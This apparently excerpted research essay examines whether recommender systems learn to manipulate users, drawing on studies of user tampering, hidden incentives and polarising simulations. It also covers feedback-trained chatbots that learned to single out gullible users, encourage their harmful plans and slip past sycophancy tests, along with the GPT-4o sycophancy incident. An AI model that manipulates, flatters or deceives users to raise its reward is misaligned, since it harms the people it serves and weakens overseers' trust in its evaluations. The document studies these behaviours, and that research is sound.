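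Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the diagrams to a system trained by reinforcement learning. Its state is a record of recent behaviour, such as clicks by topic, and its reward depends on that record. They argue that this description is incomplete, because two people with the same record can have different interests. For example, Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. So they add a node for the user's hidden interests. These interests affect what the user clicks on, and earlier recommendations may have changed them.

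The resulting diagram has two routes from a recommendation to the reward. In the first, which the designers intended, the system shows an article, the user clicks on it, and the click adds to the record and raises the reward. In the second, the article changes the user's interests, which changes what she clicks on later, and the later record brings more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this second route "user tampering" and give two definitions of it.

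User tampering is learnable if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests. For this, the chain of arrows must exist and influencing her interests must raise the expected reward. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training process would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Without that effect, the viewer's click rate on partisan clips would stay at 20 per cent, so ten of them would bring only 2 clicks, and training would favour football and cookery. A policy that shows partisan clips to new viewers therefore exploits user tampering.

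reallyeli asked whether training would favour extreme content even if that content did not make people more predictable. Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison is similar, but it removes every effect on preferences. By this standard, a system could exploit tampering by making people keener without making them more predictable.

The second definition also seems too broad. Suppose a myopic system, while trying items at random, shows a few viewers three partisan clips. Those viewers then click on such clips 80 per cent of the time, and the system learns to show more of these clips to anyone with that history. It would not have learned this in the world of fixed preferences, so it meets the definition, even though it never recommended items less likely to be clicked in order to change anyone. A stricter test would compare only what the two policies recommend to people the system has not yet changed.

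Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from tampering with a reward function, in which a system interferes with how its results are scored. In user tampering, the system changes how the user, who is part of its environment, responds to recommendations. Her clicks determine the score, but the rule that a click earns a point stays as the designers wrote it. The distinction matters in practice because several proposed solutions to reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity does not affect what the system observes next, whereas a user's interests do affect her next click.

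### Why an incentive is not yet a behaviour

None of this establishes that any recommender system steers its users. In this literature, an incentive for a behaviour means only that the behaviour would raise the system's reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system may have an incentive and not act on it, perhaps because it has too little data or training, or because it settles on a policy that is good enough and never finds a better one. They add that the incentive itself depends on how easily the system can influence people.

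Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, provide the most useful vocabulary for this objection. Their title refers to a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm's own outputs have caused. For a recommender system, this could be a change in its users' interests or in who its users are, since a feed can also improve its accuracy by driving away the people it predicts badly. They say that an incentive is:

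- present, if the behaviour would improve performance
- revealed, if the learning algorithm would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training
- pursued, if the system actually behaves that way.

In the ten-visit example, the incentive is present because changing the viewer brings in more clicks over time. A myopic algorithm hides this incentive, because later clicks play no part in its training. A long-horizon algorithm reveals it but may still not pursue it. If such an algorithm initially shows partisan clips on a random tenth of visits, only one viewer in a thousand will get three in a row at the start. Until it has seen enough of those viewers, it has no evidence that doing so raises total clicks. Krueger and colleagues also note that another incentive may dominate, such as the gain from making better predictions.

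Hiding the incentive to change viewers does not prevent a system from changing them, since a myopic system can still do so as a side effect. A system can also fail to pursue a revealed incentive, so observing whether viewers changed is not enough to tell whether the incentive was hidden or revealed.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a behavioural test of whether a system acts because of an outcome, which doesn't assume that the system has a mind. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose the viewer was certain to develop her taste for partisan clips after three visits whatever she saw. A long-horizon system would then do better to show football or cookery on those visits, collecting 1.5 clicks instead of 0.6, and switch to partisan clips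 afterwards. By this test the system intended the change in her taste, because it showed the unpopular clips early on only to bring that change about.

Now suppose she clicks on partisan clips 70 per cent of the time from the start, and watching them also changes her. Even if she would change whatever it showed her, the system would still show the clips, because she already clicks on them more often than on football. The change is a side effect. This is reallyeli's explanation of extreme content, and the test distinguishes it from Russell's even though both viewers end up watching the same videos.

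The test works only if the system adapts when conditions change. A finished model that no longer learns will keep showing the same clips whatever researchers guarantee, so they would have to retrain it under the new conditions. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender can show each viewer the comedy or drama she prefers, or show everyone addictive material. Both policies keep every viewer watching, so researchers cannot tell them apart by success alone, and training on reward favours neither. Ward and colleagues then imagine a viewer whom addictive material does not tempt. The helpful policy still succeeds with her every time, while the addictive one always fails. Researchers cannot rewrite a real viewer's tastes, but they can do so in a simulation and train the same algorithm on both versions of her.

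## Do learning algorithms find this strategy in simulations?

Learning algorithms find this strategy in simulations, at least when researchers design the simulation so that users are easy to change and changing them increases the algorithm's reward. The main evidence comes from three studies from 2020 to 2023. They are good evidence about how algorithms learn but weak evidence about people, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users change.

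### A wrong prediction that pays off later

Krueger and colleagues started with a problem so simple that any algorithm that picked up the incentive would almost certainly act on it. They call it a unit test, programmers' term for a check on one small piece of code. In each round, a learner predicts two random numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and its loss is the squared error of both predictions. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for *y*₂, *y*₁ will be exactly zero in the next round.

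Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero for both has an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for *y*₂ has an average loss of about 1.25 on that number but none on *y*₁, because its prediction for *y*₂ stops *y*₁ from varying.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, passed this test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round, and in that round no prediction for *y*₂ does better than zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals the procedure scores them, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as how fast each one learns. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 for *y*₂ has an easier task by the time it is scored,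 so it is more likely to be copied. Large populations with short intervals often failed the test, although the researchers had not changed the loss. A company that tries several ranking models and keeps the one with the best figures selects in a similar way.

Their other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round, so a learner that counts only the present round should defect every time. Population-based training often led to cooperation here too. More surprisingly, plain Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward each action will bring, sometimes did too. The researchers had set it to ignore future rewards, yet it settled on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so most cooperative moves followed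 other cooperative moves, and Q-learning credited them with the points the earlier moves had earned. These runs began from a position that favoured cooperation, and without that start the learners always defected. Even so, setting a learner to ignore future rewards evidently doesn't guarantee that it will act that way.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to her interests. Users of her type then become more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much they like the top article, and their interest in that type of article rises slightly while their interest in the others falls. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners in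 each, with and without population-based selection for accuracy.

Selection made accuracy rise faster. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster, typically until only one type was left. But when the researchers compared learners at the same accuracy, selection was associated with more shift only above 60 per cent accuracy, and with less shift at low accuracy. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can detect the incentive.

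The news feed simulation is close to Russell's wording because the score is predictive accuracy. But accuracy can also rise in the simulation because hard-to-predict users stop visiting, and Krueger and colleagues found the pattern consistent as long as the mix of users changed faster than users' interests did. The simulation therefore models a service that drives people away at least as much as one that changes them. They stress that the shift happens "by construction" and that they were testing only whether selection among learners increases it.

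### Polarise first, then satisfy

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns a point for every click. It keeps count of the posts it has recommended from each source and the clicks they received, but it has no direct information about the user's politics. There are five users, with these initial chances of clicking:

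| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in a rule for polarisation. Each right-wing post shown to a left-wing user multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, until the chance reaches a maximum of 0.75. Left-wing posts likewise make right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing posts, and centrists never change. They based the rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

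They trained a Q-learning recommender on users drawn at random from the five, then evaluated it for 10,000 episodes with each user. With the two left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of each episode recommending centrist and left-wing posts to identify the user. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts and got the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom it could not change, it mostly recommended what he already liked. It followed the same three phases with users who were not in its training set, such as one who clicked on half of all left-wing posts and 5 per cent of everything else.

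This strategy can increase total clicks from the strong left user, for example. If the recommender showed her only left-wing posts, the expected total would be 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose each right-wing post raises her chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 10 per cent (an invented figure). Seven right-wing posts then raise that chance to its ceiling of 0.75, and the expected total is 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks. If each right-wing post raised her chance by only 2 per cent, showing her any would lower the expected total, and the best policy would be to show her only left-wing posts.

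Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends posts at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks to whichever source has drawn the most clicks per post. It scored about as well as the trained recommender. They find this worrying because training kept settling on the polarising policy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. But the ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarises people, though by accident. Its score therefore doesn't show how well a recommender could do without polarising anyone. A better comparison would be with a recommender trained on users whose preferences stay fixed, as in their own definition of user tampering.

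The recommender in this study gains when users click more, but users who click more are not necessarily more predictable. The best guess about whether the moderate left user will click on a left-wing post is right 70 per cent of the time at the start, 50 per cent once she clicks on half of them, and 75 per cent when her click rate reaches its maximum. The study therefore supports the claim that a system can learn to change people to get more clicks later, but not the claim that it does so by making them more predictable.

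### Users who choose less erratically

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which Russell co-wrote, does connect engagement with predictability. In its simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is the content of each item. The value of an item to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The recommender shows a set of items and the user picks one, with

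P(item) ∝ (item's share of the set) × e^(β × value)

β measures how consistently a user chooses. Suppose half the items match her preference perfectly and half are at right angles to it. She picks a matching item 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 98 per cent of the time with β = 4. With the higher β, she is easier to predict and also gets more value from the same selection.

The researchers made β depend on where a user is on the circle, with one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees. Users start at around 130 degrees and tend to move towards preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy, an idea the researchers adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. A recommender can therefore draw users towards 270 degrees, where they choose very consistently, by filling their feeds with items from that region.

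The researchers trained one recommender to maximise the value of the current choice and another to maximise value over the long run. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | Myopic recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 |
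| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The preferences she would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement, but the items it led people to choose scored zero on average under their initial preferences. If a user's preferences shift by 140 degrees, from 130 to 270, an item that now suits her perfectly would have scored −0.77 before. With random recommendations, users mostly drifted the other way, towards 80 degrees. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less strongly.

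The researchers say they varied β to "showcase" the incentive to make users more predictable, and that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learning system would act on it. They add that not all real settings will have that property. Their users also have to pick something from every set and can't scroll past it or leave. A circle has no extremes, so the simulation can't test Russell's premise that people with extreme political views are easier to predict.

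### What such a result can prove

These simulations can refute the idea that an ordinary learning algorithm could never find such a strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned from clicks alone to exploit the fact that opposing posts polarise people and that polarised people click more. This supports Russell's view that an algorithm doesn't need much intelligence to manipulate people. Simulations are also good for comparing algorithms. When gradient descent passes Krueger and colleagues' test and population-based training fails it, the difference must come from the training procedure, because everything else is the same.

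These simulations can't prove that people are this easy to steer, which was what Freitas-Groff doubted, because the researchers decide how much there is to gain from changing someone. If each post had an effect of 2 per cent instead of 10, the same algorithm would not steer the strong left user. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because, given enough training, it provably approaches the best policy. That was sensible for their purpose, but it makes the result close to a calculation of the best policy in a world they designed. The deep-learning versions that industry uses have no such guarantee, and Kasirzadeh and Evans list a replication with one of them as future work.

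This matters for Russell's July 2023 testimony, which cites *Estimating and Penalizing* in support. The paper assumes the second link, because the researchers made people with certain preferences easier to forecast. It shows that a long-horizon recommender will exploit such people if they exist. It doesn't quite show that predictability drives the steering, because it compares long horizons with short ones. Retraining the long-horizon recommender with β equal everywhere would test this more directly. If the recommender still moved people as far, something other than predictability would explain the steering.

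The same paper also suggests a way to answer the objection that the researchers invented their users. They trained a neural network on 7,500 records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, without giving it the rules by which preferences changed. The network estimated users' preferences almost as well as a method that had the rules. If this worked on a real platform's records, researchers could use data to set a simulation's rules for how preferences change. But the method needs a correct account of how people choose between items given their preferences, and the researchers tested it only on simulated users.

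### Language models as users

Many recent simulations use language models to play the users, so researchers don't have to write an equation for how opinions change. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) argue that equations miss a lot because they treat a calm post and an aggressive one as identical if both take the same position. In their simulated network, a language model writes the posts and determines how each reader's opinion changes. The model receives a post and a description of the reader's current stance and stubbornness. It then returns one of eleven stances, which the researchers convert into a number between −1 and 1.

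The recommender either adds connections between users or shows posts to people outside the writer's network. It picks people by how many connections they share with the writer, or by a combination of closeness in the network and similarity of opinion. Recommendations left opinions more spread out and, on average, further from neutral, by up to 0.12. This gives some support to the first link, that feeds change opinions. But both kinds of recommendation also mean that more people read each post, so some of the effect may come from reading more. The recommender follows fixed rules and receives no reward, so it could not have learned to steer anyone.

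*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests recommenders that do learn. The researchers simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys, starting from real Amazon records. In each of 15 cycles, every shopper chose one item from a list, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the new choices. They compared older recommenders, which score each item, with generative ones, which produce a code for the next item piece by piece. The range of items each shopper saw generally narrowed less with the generative recommenders, and larger models preserved more variety. Because these results measure only what the recommender shows, we can't tell from them whether the shoppers themselves became more predictable. The researchers also tied each shopper's updated profile to her original one, which limited how far she could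 drift, much as the ceiling of 0.75 limited Kasirzadeh and Evans's users.

*SimUSER* (2025) comes closer to showing a change of taste. Its recommender offered 50 simulated viewers only action and horror films, and the viewers then rated 500 randomly selected films. They came to rate those two genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and generally rated very different genres lower. The paper presents this as a replication of the exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. But a language model playing someone who has scrolled through 50 pages of action and horror may instead infer that this person likes those genres, which would produce the same ratings as a real change of taste.

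*PRISM-X* (2026) compared chatbots' conversations with real and simulated users and found large differences. Real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots, while simulated users were more sycophantic. In conversations with real users, sycophancy on one side tended to increase it on the other, but chatbots became less sycophantic after simulated users became more so. *PRISM-X* warns that simulated conversations may therefore become less like human ones as they continue. Although the study covers chatbots rather than feeds, this is a serious concern for simulations of steering, which depend on small effects adding up over many exchanges.

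### Chatbots trained on users' approval

The clearest recent examples of learned manipulation come from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collecting new conversations and ratings before each further round of training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers.

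In one scenario, simulated users tell a chatbot acting as a therapist that they are tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most reward sound advice, but a few gullible ones reward encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from background information about their character and to encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the tests contained nothing that resembled the gullible users. An audit of a recommender system that looks only at average users could fail in the same way.

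Another scenario is closer to user tampering. A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, then decides and continues the conversation. Williams and colleagues assumed that users who go ahead have a good experience and give better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It influenced what users did because this improved their later feedback, the kind of incentive that Russell attributes to recommender systems. However, the influence worked within a two-turn conversation, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic.

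Williams and colleagues were surprised by how quickly the models learned all this, within a few rounds of training and with no exploration beyond random variation in their answers. This is probably because a slightly more encouraging reply already gets slightly better feedback, so training can reach extreme behaviour through small changes that are each rewarded immediately. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, by contrast, had to give up clicks for several posts before it gained any. The ease with which chatbots learn to flatter is therefore weak evidence that recommenders learn to sacrifice clicks now for more later. Training over longer conversations might have provided stronger evidence, but when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, they found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods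 to change the result.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. The trained models usually won more often, and most measures of harmful content rose. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for one model but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for the other. El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. The simulated audience members had fixed characters, so the models could learn to appeal to them but not to change them.

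Training on real users' reactions can also produce behaviour that is silly rather than manipulative. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions, which people tend to give when they are ending a conversation. The share of its messages containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye when the user didn't want to leave. An optimiser learns whichever way of earning reward is easiest to find in its data, which is unlikely to be changing a person's character.

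At least one such failure has occurred in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model began "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that the company started to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). The case makes Williams and colleagues' results more credible, because a similar kind of training seems to have contributed to similar behaviour with real people. It is not evidence of a long-term strategy, since OpenAI's diagnosis in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

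## Must the system plan ahead, and do deployed systems do so?

A recommender system can change its users without planning ahead, because showing people more of what they already like may be enough to strengthen the liking. Planning matters for the third link in Russell's claim, because a myopic system is not trained to accept fewer clicks now in exchange for more later. A company can still select for that behaviour when it decides which version of the system to keep. The best-documented deployed systems count rewards over a single post, a few hours or several weeks.

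### How far ahead deployed systems look

Most platforms keep their ranking code confidential, but X published much of its own in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, explain how that code works. For each request, the system gathers about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple model narrows the pool, and a neural network estimates how likely the user is to like, repost, reply to or otherwise react to each remaining post. Each post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, in which a reply counts 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. X released a new version in January 2026 that still adds up weighted probabilities, but in the weights it published in August, a reply counts 5 instead of 13.5.

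Every term in this sum is a reaction to the post itself, so the formula is myopic. If a user's opinions drifted over a year, her reactions would change and so would the ranking, but no post would score higher for having caused the drift. The generative recommenders in Yang and colleagues' simulation are also myopic, insofar as they learn only to predict a shopper's next item.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), by researchers at Google, YouTube and the University of Texas, says that most practical systems estimate only immediate engagement. It proposes SlateQ, a method that instead estimates the long-term engagement that follows from showing a whole set of items. The researchers tested SlateQ on YouTube.

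*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes another reinforcement learning system that YouTube was already using. It is one of many models that pick candidates from millions of videos for a separate ranking model. The reward reflects several kinds of user activity and is zero for a video that the user does not click on. For each recommendation, the system adds up rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours. It therefore credits a documentary for leading someone to watch three more that evening, but it does not credit a clip for videos she watches next month because the clip made her keener on politics.

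The system's training also makes it hard to find a strategy like that of Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, which polarised simulated users first and satisfied them afterwards. The system learns from logs of what earlier versions recommended. Chen and colleagues correct for differences in how often the new and old versions would choose a given video, but they leave out the corrections for later recommendations to keep the estimates stable. If an opposing political post is worth showing only when agreeable posts follow it, and earlier versions seldom showed that sequence, the logs contain little evidence of the opposing post's value.

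*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses the same kind of algorithm with a correction that covers several steps. This correction should make such sequences easier to learn, but the system still adds up reward only within a session.

The longest documented span is for Facebook's notifications. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) explain in *Horizon* that the company used to score each notification by a weighted sum of predicted responses, which missed any benefit that appeared much later. For some notifications, they replaced this with deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network. The system chooses whether to send or drop each notification. It is rewarded for the user's activity on Facebook and penalised for each notification it sends. For people who manage Facebook pages, the training data covered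 several weeks, and Gauci and colleagues report that daily, weekly and monthly measures all improved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls this the clearest public account of what such a system needs to run in a live product.

A system like this could learn that regular notifications make people return more often. It is much less likely to learn to change their views on immigration, because it controls only whether to send a notification, not what their feed contains.

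Horizon also includes a check that bears directly on Russell's argument. Before training, it tests whether any recorded feature of the user's situation both depends on the system's actions and predicts reward. Everitt and colleagues look for the same path, from decision through user to reward, in their diagrams. If there is no such feature, engineers can treat the problem as a bandit and ignore later effects. Engineers who find one have established that the system can gain by changing something about the user, though it may be as trivial as how many notifications she has received today.

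The descriptions of Facebook's and YouTube's models are old, and the companies may have replaced these models since. Each description also covers only one of many components, so we can't tell from either how far ahead a whole platform plans.

### Selection by A/B testing

A company can select for long-term effects even if none of its models plans for them. In an A/B test, it gives a new version to a random group of users, compares them with everyone else, and keeps whichever version does better. Chen and colleagues improved YouTube's system through a series of such tests, each lasting several days, and mainly report the effects on viewing time. One change raised it by 0.85 per cent, and another by only 0.07 per cent, which was still statistically significant. Tests this sensitive could detect the small gains that Freitas-Groff expected noise to hide, provided that the gains appear while the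 test is running.

Suppose a new ranking makes people slightly more partisan. Their viewing time is 1 per cent lower in the first month, while they see clips they don't yet care for, and 2 per cent higher in each month after that (the numbers are invented). Staff would reject the ranking after a five-day or one-month test. After a three-month test, they would find an average gain of 1 per cent and keep it. The ranking model could be entirely myopic, and the staff might never learn why viewing had increased. Krueger and colleagues simulated this kind of selection with population-based training.

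How strongly testing selects for steering depends on how long the tests last. Samsun Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026), says platforms generally run tests for weeks or months, whereas tastes in music develop over years. Testing is also a slow way to search, because a team compares a few versions that differ for engineering reasons and can find a ranking that steers people profitably only if someone happens to build one. Automation could speed this up. Horizon estimates from logs how a new policy would perform, and Gauci and colleagues say engineers can use those estimates to search through settings automatically, without a live test for each.

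Small changes could also accumulate without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues explain that once YouTube adopts a new version, that version supplies the training data for the next experiment, so later results cannot be compared with the earlier system. The control group in each test has also been using the previous version. A company could therefore run many successful tests without knowing how much its users had changed since the first.

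### How drift arises without planning

Suppose a myopic video app can show a viewer either chess or gardening. Her interest in chess is 0.2 and her interest in gardening is 0.1, on a scale where 0 means that she clicks half the time. This gives chess a 55 per cent chance of a click and gardening 52 per cent, so the app shows her chess. Each chess video then changes her interest in chess:

next interest = (1 + *k*) × current interest + *b*

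In the simplest model in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), each chess video the app shows a user changes her interest in chess by *k* times her current interest, plus a constant *b*. If *k* is 0.1 and *b* is zero, each video increases her interest by a tenth, from 0.2 to 0.22 and then to 0.242. This puts chess further ahead of gardening, so the app keeps showing it. If *k* is −0.1 and *b* is 0.1, each video closes a tenth of the gap between her interest and 1, and an interest of 1 corresponds to a click rate of 73 per cent.

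| Chess videos shown | Chance of a click if *k* = 0.1 and *b* = 0 | Chance of a click if *k* = −0.1 and *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 63% | 67% |
| 20 | 79% | 71% |
| 30 | 97% | 72% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% |

In general, the viewer's interest settles at −*b*/*k* when *k* is between −2 and 0. When *k* is positive, her interest keeps moving away from that balance point unless it starts there. With *k* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, the balance point is zero, so if she started at −0.2 and had to watch the same videos, her interest would fall just as steadily. A myopic app would stop showing her chess long before her interest fell very far.

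The runaway case matters for Russell's claim because the viewer becomes much easier to predict. Over the first thirty videos, the entropy of her response to a chess video falls from 0.99 bits to 0.19. If we treat her interest as an opinion, the first two links hold. The third does not, because the app always chose the video she was most likely to click on, so it never gave up a click.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user with 100 possible interests who saw five items at a time for 5,000 rounds. Clicking on an item or passing it over changed her interest in it, by an amount that varied between items. A recommender that had access to her current interests and showed her the five strongest changed her interests faster than two standard bandit algorithms did. Random recommendations also changed them, but much more slowly. The fastest recommender picked the items that could change her interests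 most, whatever her current interests were. It strengthened some interests and weakened others, whereas recommenders that followed her interests strengthened them. Jiang and colleagues say that this recommender also maximises long-term engagement, which seems doubtful if it keeps showing her items she has come to dislike.

Kalimeris and colleagues reached a similar result at Facebook in 2021. According to Facebook's summary of their work, they assumed that people come to like recommended items slightly more if the items already suit them, and slightly less otherwise. Under that assumption, a user's preferences never settle unless something intervenes, and her chance of liking any given item moves towards either 1 or 0. The effect is stronger when the system chooses less randomly. But the result depends mostly on the assumption, much as the result in the chess example depends on a positive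 *k*. Whether real people behave this way has to be tested.

A feedback loop that settles can still change people a great deal. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a bandit algorithm designed for fixed tastes, although users' tastes move towards whatever it shows them, in ever smaller steps. A setting, *a*, controls how strongly the algorithm favours the item with the highest predicted enjoyment. If two items differ by 0.1 in predicted enjoyment, it shows the higher-scoring one 2.0 times as often as the other when *a* = 7 and 2.2 times as often when *a* = 8. In an example with three items, users who started with different tastes all ended up with the same tastes at *a* = 7, but with different tastes at *a* = 8.

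Lankireddy and colleagues prove that all users end up with the same tastes if *a* is below 2/‖*W*‖², where ‖*W*‖ measures the size of the matrix describing the items. That limit is 1 in this example, so the guarantee is very cautious. Below it, a user's final tastes depend only on the catalogue, not on her original tastes. The algorithm's estimate of her tastes eventually becomes accurate even though its assumption is false, so accurate forecasts are not evidence that a system has left someone unchanged.

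A feed can also narrow because the system estimates its users' tastes wrongly. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives the example of a film recommender that learns from ratings of its own recommendations. It wrongly estimates that two people have the same tastes and shows them increasingly similar films. A feedback loop does not always narrow what each person chooses. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers. Individuals bought a more varied mix over time, while the customers as a whole concentrated on fewer products.

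### Boredom, events and exploration

In Knight's model, someone enjoys a style of music more as she becomes familiar with it, until she gets bored of it. A platform that treats familiarity as a sign of quality keeps playing what she responds to now, and may drop an unfamiliar style before she has heard enough to like it. Knight gives the example of hip-hop, which took two decades to become the top-selling music in America. An algorithm that tested it on disco fans in 1978 would probably have dropped it.

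In *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, Dolan (2026) reports that Knight checked his proofs with 1,000 simulated trials and used no data from real listeners. In the model, the mistaken platform eventually stops trying anything new. It can also get stuck alternating between a poor item and a good one it has played too often, because it never learns that listeners would enjoy the good one again after a break. Moderate errors in its predictions help listeners by making it play favourites less often and try unfamiliar styles, but too much randomness harms them.

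Knight's model complicates Russell's argument in two ways. First, the platform's forecasts become extremely accurate while its listeners enjoy listening less and less, so predictability and engagement can move in opposite directions. Second, the platform would do better if it planned further ahead, because it would then give listeners a break from their favourites and introduce new styles. The harm in this model comes from short-sightedness, whereas in Russell's argument it comes from a system that benefits from later changes in people.

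Outside events can reverse a loop, but mainly early on. Suppose that, in the runaway case, a cheating scandal lowers the viewer's interest in chess by 0.6. If this happened after ten chess videos, her click rate would fall from 63 to 48 per cent, and the app would switch to gardening. After thirty videos, her click rate would fall only from 97 to 95 per cent, and the app would keep showing chess. In the settling case, her click rate would gradually return to 73 per cent no matter when the scandal happened, as long as the app kept showing her chess.

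Exploration usually slows drift because it spreads a user's attention over more items. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, it slowed drift most when the catalogue grew steadily, so that no item came up too often. But adding a little randomness to the recommender that knew the user's interests made those interests change faster, because it turned up items with a stronger influence on them.

### Telling steering from drift

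Planned steering and unplanned drift can both leave a user more interested in one topic and easier to predict, so telling them apart requires evidence of how the system chose items before the user changed. Planning would be a plausible explanation if a platform's logs showed that the system repeatedly chose items that were less likely to be clicked than others available, and that those items made people click more later.

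Exploration could produce logs similar to those of a system that plans ahead. Chen and colleagues' system, for instance, can draw some recommendations from lower-ranked videos. But ordinary exploration should decline as a system's estimates of someone's tastes become more certain, and it should not favour items that change people over items that don't but whose appeal is equally uncertain. A system can also plan without giving up immediate clicks, as when it chooses between two clips that are equally likely to get a click today. Researchers would then have to check whether it consistently picks the clip that does more to change the viewer.

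Engineers could also retrain the same model to count only the immediate response. If the early sacrifices disappeared, the longer horizon probably caused them. If users still changed just as much, most of the change was drift. This control is imperfect because some of Krueger and colleagues' learners behaved as if future rewards counted even when their horizon was set to zero.

Selection by A/B testing would show up in a company's records of its experiments, including the versions it rejected. The most informative cases would be versions that did worse at first, did better later, and won because the test was long enough. After such a test, the company could return both groups to the same feed. If the group that had used the winning version still clicked more, the version had changed its users. If not, the version probably just ranked items better.

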